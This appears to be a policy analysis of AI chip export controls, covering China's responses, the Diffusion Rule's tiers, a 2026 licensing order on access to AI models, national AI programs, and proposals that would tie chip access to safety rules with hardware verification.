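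China's use of its leverage also gave its customers a reason to become less dependent on it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in the company that owns the Mountain Pass mine and guaranteed a minimum price for its products for ten years. The guarantee protects the company from a fall in prices like the one that ruined the mine's previous owner after China lifted its quotas. New processing plants take years to build, so China will probably keep its leverage through several more rounds of negotiation.

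### Turning down chips that were for sale

China has also discouraged its companies from buying chips that the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and were similarly reluctant about the H200.

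The most likely purpose was to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Rhodium describes Beijing as giving up American chips to drive self-reliance. China's ability to refuse the chips also weakens one American argument for selling them, which is that sales keep China dependent. The security complaint may also have been sincere, since members of Congress were then proposing to require location tracking in exported chips.

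ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would provide about as much compute as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The applications suggest that the two companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite their government's reluctance, and that they expected the government to tolerate their using the chips abroad.

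For about a year, China could protect its chipmakers at home while its leading developers trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. The policy shifted sales to Chinese suppliers, though China may have ended up with fewer chips in total. The November rule makes the policy harder on Chinese developers, because those that lose their foreign compute have to rely on the chips available in China.

### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

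Some American controls have also restricted countries that Washington had no wish to keep from developing AI. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which other sources call the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers:

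1. The United States and 18 favored allies could buy chips almost freely.
2. Most other countries had quotas. Each could receive 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and more if its government or data center companies accepted American security conditions.
3. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained excluded.

The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, the files that contain what a model has learned.

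The middle tier was meant to keep chips from leaking to China and to keep the largest data centers in trusted countries. But it offended many governments that regarded themselves as allies. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists ten members of the European Union among the favored destinations. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, faced quotas. The European Commission objected publicly on the day of the announcement. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) that the quotas covered a wide range of mainstream products regardless of their use. Microsoft, which like the association had sales to lose, warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers.

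The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including the control on model weights. No country ever reached its quota, so any effect the rule had on national policies came from the expectation of being short of chips. It is therefore a brief case of the anticipatory effect, since governments had only four months to respond.

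The Gulf states began negotiating with the United States after BIS extended its licensing requirement for AI chips to much of the Middle East in October 2023. G42, the leading AI company of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, American officials approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company. According to Legal 500, most shipments to the Emirates now have a presumption of approval, and some approved buyers need no license.

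The United Arab Emirates gave up Chinese suppliers in return for American chips, so in this case the controls brought a state closer to the United States. The country could offer cheap energy and large sums of money, which few other countries in the middle tier could match.

Malaysia's response was less settled. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Two months later the government began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips. In November 2026, as Washington prepared to add Malaysia to its licensing list, the trade ministry said the country would not let itself "be used to get around export controls". The Vanguard USA reports that data centers there will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia moved toward the American position each time, but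 under pressure, and its data center industry depends on both American chips and Chinese tenants.

### A license to use a model

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to the use of finished AI models, which affected its closest allies as much as anyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as users abroad. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The reported reason for the order was the models' ability to find serious flaws in widely used software.

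The directive went further than the Diffusion Rule, whose model controls had covered the transfer of a model's weights but not its use over a network. It kept this family of models off the market only briefly. The Commerce Department authorized release to some trusted partners the same month, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. By late November, a later version, Fable 5.2, was the leading public model in a comparison cited by Tom's Hardware.

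Even a short interruption can change how a foreign government judges its risks. Chips keep working after a supplier stops selling them, but a closed model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users can lose access in a day. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They expect this dependence to become more serious as network defense comes to require the best models, though they acknowledge that most successful attacks still exploit basic security failures.

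### National AI programs

Many governments now fund their own AI models and data centers, often citing the danger of relying on foreign technology. The table lists some of the larger programs and each government's tier under the Diffusion Rule.

| Government | Decision | Tier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | March 2024 | Middle | About $1.25 billion approved over five years |
| Canada | April 2024 | Favored | C$2 billion budgeted for compute |
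| European Union | February 2025 | Ten members favored, 17 in the middle | €200 billion target, mostly from private investors |
| South Korea | December 2025 | Favored | About $7 billion in the 2026 budget |

The timing and the tiers suggest that the Diffusion Rule did not cause most of this spending. India and Canada had decided to spend the money before the rule existed. South Korea, which could have bought chips freely under the rule, made one of the largest commitments. The European target came a month after the rule, but it also followed the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion American data center project, and DeepSeek's success with a cheap model. All of these decisions came before the June 2026 directive, and budgets adopted since then are too recent to show much about its effect.

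Governments have spent less than they have announced. They are committed to approved budgets but may take years to spend them, while the European figure is an amount that officials hope to raise. India has used some of its budget to give researchers and companies subsidized access to AI chips, with about 38,000 available by late 2025.

Most of these programs also buy American chips. India's come mainly from Nvidia, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies. A national data center gives a country control over which models it runs and who sees its data, but it offers little protection against future chip controls because the country will need new chips within a few years. Producing chips domestically is much harder than developing models, and few governments outside China have tried to replace Nvidia.

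Most states may also be unable to afford to keep up with the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a budget that covers one today would cover between an eighth and a forty-third of the cost in three years. They recommend that smaller states concentrate on running models themselves, negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbors and keep open models as a backup.

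The best open models are mostly Chinese, so the reserve that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend can create a different dependence. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, more than of any other family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This popularity doesn't show that American restrictions drove users to China, because the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models are also widely used across the American economy, where nobody faced such restrictions. The committee attributed this to their low cost, near-frontier performance and adaptability. Foreign users presumably like them for the same reasons.

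Controls do give users one reason to prefer open models, because a developer can't switch off a model that a user has already downloaded. Users could still lose legal access to it. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since Moonshot released K3, and an employee of a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear a ban on downloading and deploying them in the United States. Under such a ban, a foreign company that built its products on Chinese models might be unable to sell those products to American customers.

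## What the evidence implies for the design of AI controls

The longest experience with supply controls comes from nuclear weapons, but only part of it applies to AI. The table lists the main differences and whether each makes controls on AI chips more or less likely to work than controls on nuclear equipment.

| Difference | Effect on AI controls |
|---|---|
| A few nuclear weapons change a state's position, while AI capability depends on a large amount of compute | Small leaks matter less |
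| The AI frontier keeps moving | The control never finishes its job |
| Chips go out of date in a few years, while centrifuges can run for decades | More likely to work |
| Advanced chips need rarer equipment than simple centrifuges | More likely to work |
| People can copy models and methods, but not enriched uranium | Less likely to work |
| Chips have a huge civilian market | Less likely to work |
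| Nearly every government wants AI, while few want nuclear weapons | Less likely to work |

Enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs can transform a state's military position, but 10,000 smuggled H100s would add less than 0.2 percent to the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are hard to stockpile because developers need each new generation to stay competitive. He also notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. These numbers measure how many sellers a buyer can turn to today, and are a weaker guide to how many others could learn to make the item if buyers had no choice.

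Software is much harder to control. Gallagher and colleagues expect that attempts to deny access to a technology will fail if it is almost entirely software. In 2023 they thought the most powerful governments and companies would consider controls on AI neither feasible nor desirable. The United States had already restricted AI chips by then, so it was feasible to control at least the hardware.

The last difference in the table removes one of the main benefits of delay. A slower nuclear program gives a government more time to lose interest, as Brazil's did. China is very unlikely to lose interest in AI, so the value of delaying its progress depends almost entirely on how other governments use the time.

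Some better precedents come from outside the nuclear field. Chipmaking equipment resembles India's cryogenic engine, because few organizations know how to make either and drawings alone are not enough to build them. An AI model is more like India's supercomputer, which engineers built from processors they could buy.

### Equipment or chips, alone or with allies

Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued for controls on chipmaking equipment in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). Without the equipment, China would have to keep importing advanced chips. A lithography machine is also much harder to smuggle than a chip. But a chip control can reduce a country's compute within months, while an equipment control has little effect until the factories it prevents would have opened.

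Critics reply that equipment controls help Chinese toolmakers. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that companies building chip factories in China must now show that at least half their equipment is Chinese. The government's eventual goal is 100 percent. Revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, rose 30 percent in the first half of 2025. But a toolmaker can grow quickly by selling simpler machines, so this growth doesn't show that Naura can replace the most advanced foreign ones.

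The worst combination for the controlling government would be to block chips but keep selling the machines that make them. Chinese chipmakers would then be in the position of the cotton spinners in Napoleon's empire.

The United States needs allies to control equipment, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines. In October 2023 BIS added equipment to its list, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The United States can more easily restrict chips on its own, as long as American companies design the best ones. Supporters of acting alone value the speed, while critics worry that foreign manufacturers will stop using American parts.

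The November 2026 rule on remote access increases that risk. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule covers foreign products containing the relevant American items, with no *de minimis* exception. A foreign manufacturer therefore gains nothing by reducing its American content unless it removes all of it. The satellite controls of 1999 had the same feature, and a European company responded by advertising satellites free of controlled American parts.

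### Fixed or moving thresholds

A threshold can fail because it measures the wrong thing, as the 2022 test of link speed did. In 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing performance relative to its size. BIS also required exporters to notify it before selling some chips just below the limit, so officials could react before a new product shipped in volume.

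Even a good measure becomes outdated if the limit never changes. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, the best chip will be about 11 times as fast in five years. A buyer held to today's limit would fall steadily further behind, which is what a government seeking the largest possible lead wants. But the limit would also cover more and more ordinary products, as CoCom's limits did when they restricted personal computers.

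With a moving threshold, the controlling government always allows exports of chips that are, for example, two generations old. This keeps the list of controlled chips short and gives exporters some sales. Jake Sullivan rejected the approach in 2022 because he thought a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. It does make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to compete, since the imported chips improve every year.

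A fixed limit on total compute can become looser over time as algorithms improve. The November 2026 rule's limit of about 758 H100s is too low to train DeepSeek's V3 as quickly as DeepSeek did in 2024. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed each year to a third of the previous year's level, a developer could match V3 two years later in the same time with about 230 chips. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to hold developers to the same capability, though a fixed limit would still keep them away from the frontier as it advances.

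### Hardware, remote access or models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the case for controlling compute. Training requires large, power-hungry facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to chips, and compute is easy to count. Algorithms and finished models are harder to detect, restrict and count.

If a control covers only chip shipments, companies in the excluded state can still rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for Chinese companies.

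Supporters of allowing some chip rental through the cloud point out that a provider can identify its customers and cut them off, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Critics reply that renters get better chips than they could legally import, and that providers have little reason to turn away a large customer. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A company could meet that condition and still rent almost half its capacity to Chinese developers.

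The November rule also requires a license if a data center trains or supplies models for restricted companies, Jones Day reports. Without this provision, a Chinese company could have paid someone else to do the training. But the rule can't restrict access to an open model that anyone may download. Controls on closed models are easier to enforce because the developer runs them, but the June 2026 order cut off allies along with everyone else. Chips therefore seem the best target, with limits on renting them to prevent evasion. Model controls make more sense for restricting a specific dangerous ability than for keeping a country behind.

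### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang's company stood to earn billions from the sales, but his argument deserves an answer on its merits. It has five premises:

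1. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips and would find it costly to switch once they had built their software around them.
2. The Chinese government would let them buy the chips.
3. The imported chips would replace Chinese ones instead of adding to them.
4. Chinese chipmakers would then earn less, learn more slowly and stay behind.
5. The resulting dependence would be worth more to the United States than the extra compute would be to China.

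The first premise is largely true. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. So Chinese developers can remain dependent on Nvidia even when the United States doesn't sell them its best chips.

China's own decisions count against the second premise. In January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies to buy H200s only when "necessary", according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance had each been ready to order over 200,000. In May, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but two months later an American official said shipments were still "very few", according to The Standard's *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates, fails to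 ignite shares*. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) described a tentative Chinese plan to let a handful of the largest AI companies buy small numbers of the chip.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or a little over 1 percent of China's compute. Chinese buyers had reportedly wanted more than 2 million in 2026, which would have added about a third to China's compute. The Chinese government evidently let in enough chips to relieve a few developers without giving up the market.

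The third premise depends on whether Chinese factories have chips left to sell. Suppose they can make a million chips a year, each half as fast as an imported one. If customers already buy every chip and want more, importing 200,000 raises the country's compute by 40 percent and displaces no Chinese chips. If customers have all the compute they want, they may cancel two Chinese chips for each import, which leaves total compute the same but cuts Chinese sales by 40 percent. Huawei has been raising prices because of shortages, so China in 2026 looks much more like the first case.

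Imports could still hurt Chinese chipmakers later, when supply catches up with demand. But the government can respond with subsidies and quotas, which weakens the fourth premise. In January it was considering requiring anyone who buys H200s to also buy a certain share of Chinese chips.

The fifth premise is weaker if China expects another cutoff and prepares for it, as customers do in Clayton and colleagues' model. The cutoffs since 2019 would make it hard for the United States to persuade China that chips will keep coming.

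The dependence argument might have been right in 2018, before China had much experience of being cut off. By 2026 the Chinese government was protecting its chipmakers whether or not the United States allowed sales. Selling older chips would therefore do more to increase China's compute over the next few years than to slow the growth of its chip industry. A government that wants to slow Chinese AI has a reason not to sell them in large numbers.

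### Access in return for safety rules

Belfield proposes making access to chips conditional on safety regulation. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the most powerful models and check that countries enforced them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without international inspections. The agreement would develop in four phases:

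1. Chip companies give each advanced chip an identity number and report its transfers to a registry.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for its chips, and auditors check some of them at random.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that don't take part in the agency.

Under Belfield's proposal, an excluded state that joined would gain a legal supply of chips and some assurance that its rivals were following the same safety rules. Under the existing controls, Chinese companies can't gain access to the best chips by behaving more safely. Gallagher and colleagues call arrangements like the one Belfield proposes cooperative management, and find that they have been weaker than many people wanted but more sustainable than denial. Gibbons's finding that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to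 join nonproliferation agreements also supports the proposal.

China would have several reasons to refuse. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets from its data centers, and the Soviet Union long rejected on-site inspections for similar reasons. China might doubt that compliance would bring lasting access, since a later American government could add new conditions. It might also object to a system in which a few countries decide who may have advanced chips. The strongest sign that it might refuse is that it has limited purchases of the H200, a chip it could have had without accepting any safety rules.

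Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The proposal would then mainly affect countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and have already accepted security conditions to get them. It would give these countries a reason to regulate AI but would not settle the rivalry between the United States and China. It would also be less effective if Huawei could sell them comparable chips without conditions.

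Inspectors would need a way to check how a country uses its chips. Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies already keep billing records, and software can recognize AI training from a cluster's power use and data traffic with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers have not systematically tested that software against users who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 can count its own operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's internal software could tamper with them.

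A secure meter built into the chip would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari warns that chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies by then, and a meter in Nvidia's chips would not measure work done on Huawei's. Meanwhile, governments have to rely on paperwork. National Law Review reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers.

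Ansari thinks a treaty needs chips that reveal tampering, but they don't have to prevent it. International nuclear inspections work in a similar way. But a device that reports to foreigners may look like a spying tool, and Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20.

### What the delay is for

A controlling government can use delay to make AI safer, to negotiate or to build a lasting lead. These uses call for different controls.

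The time available for extra safety work depends on how long the leading developer can slow down without losing its place. Suppose it is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of an American competitor. It can pause for only one month before the competitor catches up, unless the two companies agree to pause together or their government makes them. A chip control can therefore lengthen the lead over China without producing any extra safety work.

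To negotiate, the controlling government needs something it is willing to give up. China's commerce ministry called for consultation over the November rule while threatening countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). This came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump, where Washington could have offered to relax the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

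By the earlier estimate, stopping all renting would delay Chinese models by about two to four months. That may be enough time to agree on a channel for reporting accidents, but not to build the hardware for a closely monitored treaty. The secure meters it would need are at least five and a half years away. Controls could give negotiators enough time for such a treaty only if they limited China's compute for years, or if the two sides accepted simpler methods of verification.

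A lead lasts only if the follower keeps falling behind or the leader gains something permanent before the follower catches up. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that AI leads last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and argues that governments should not give up safety rules for such a brief advantage. A small difference in test scores can hide a larger difference in ability, so his figures overstate how much of the lead disappeared. But his conclusion also holds for a lead of several months if the leader gains nothing permanent from it.

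Faster research could make a short lead much more valuable. If AI systems did most AI research and quadrupled its pace, a company six months ahead of its rival would lead by as much progress as used to take two years. Chips would also matter more, because a country with a tenth of the compute could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers.

This assumes that the leader keeps its discoveries secret. If the follower learned of each new method immediately, the gap in ability would stay about the same. So protecting research methods from theft may add more to the lead than another restriction on chips.

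Faster research also gives an excluded state more reason to sabotage the leader. An attack that stopped work for three months would deprive the leader of as much progress as it used to make in a year, and the attacker would have less time to try anything else. A leading government strengthens that incentive if it says it wants a permanent lead. It could weaken the incentive by using its lead for safety work that rivals can observe, but they would have to believe that it wasn't also racing ahead in secret.

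### Signs that a control is failing

When officials impose a control, they would ideally publish a forecast of what would happen without it, because afterward almost any outcome can look like success or failure. The table lists signs that outsiders could watch for and other possible explanations for each.

| Sign of failure | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| The markup on smuggled chips falls | The chips have become outdated |
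| China's cumulative chip production exceeds the imports it lost, after adjusting for quality | China would have built the factories anyway |
| Leading developers train on Chinese chips without falling further behind | They learned from American models' outputs |
| The gap on private tests shrinks in ability as well as in months | Methods leaked or the leaders slowed down |
| Chinese chips sell well in other countries | The Chinese government subsidizes the price |
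| Licenses and exemptions multiply | Relations have improved |

Udinmwen reports a $2.8 million markup on restricted Nvidia hardware smuggled into China. The markup gives smugglers a strong incentive, but it also means the hardware is scarce there. If the markup fell while the hardware was still up to date, the likely reason would be that smugglers were bringing in more of it or that Chinese substitutes had improved.

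Weak foreign sales of Chinese chips are not good evidence that the chips are poor, because some buyers may avoid them for legal reasons. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Strong foreign sales despite that warning would be a clear sign of trouble, because Huawei could then supply other states that the United States wants to exclude.

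A control can also fail by making the activity it was meant to limit harder to observe. Analysts know something about Chinese AI training because much of it has used Nvidia chips in large foreign data centers. If developers move that work to Huawei clusters inside China and publish less about it, the United States may be less able to tell how far behind they are, even if the control has slowed them.
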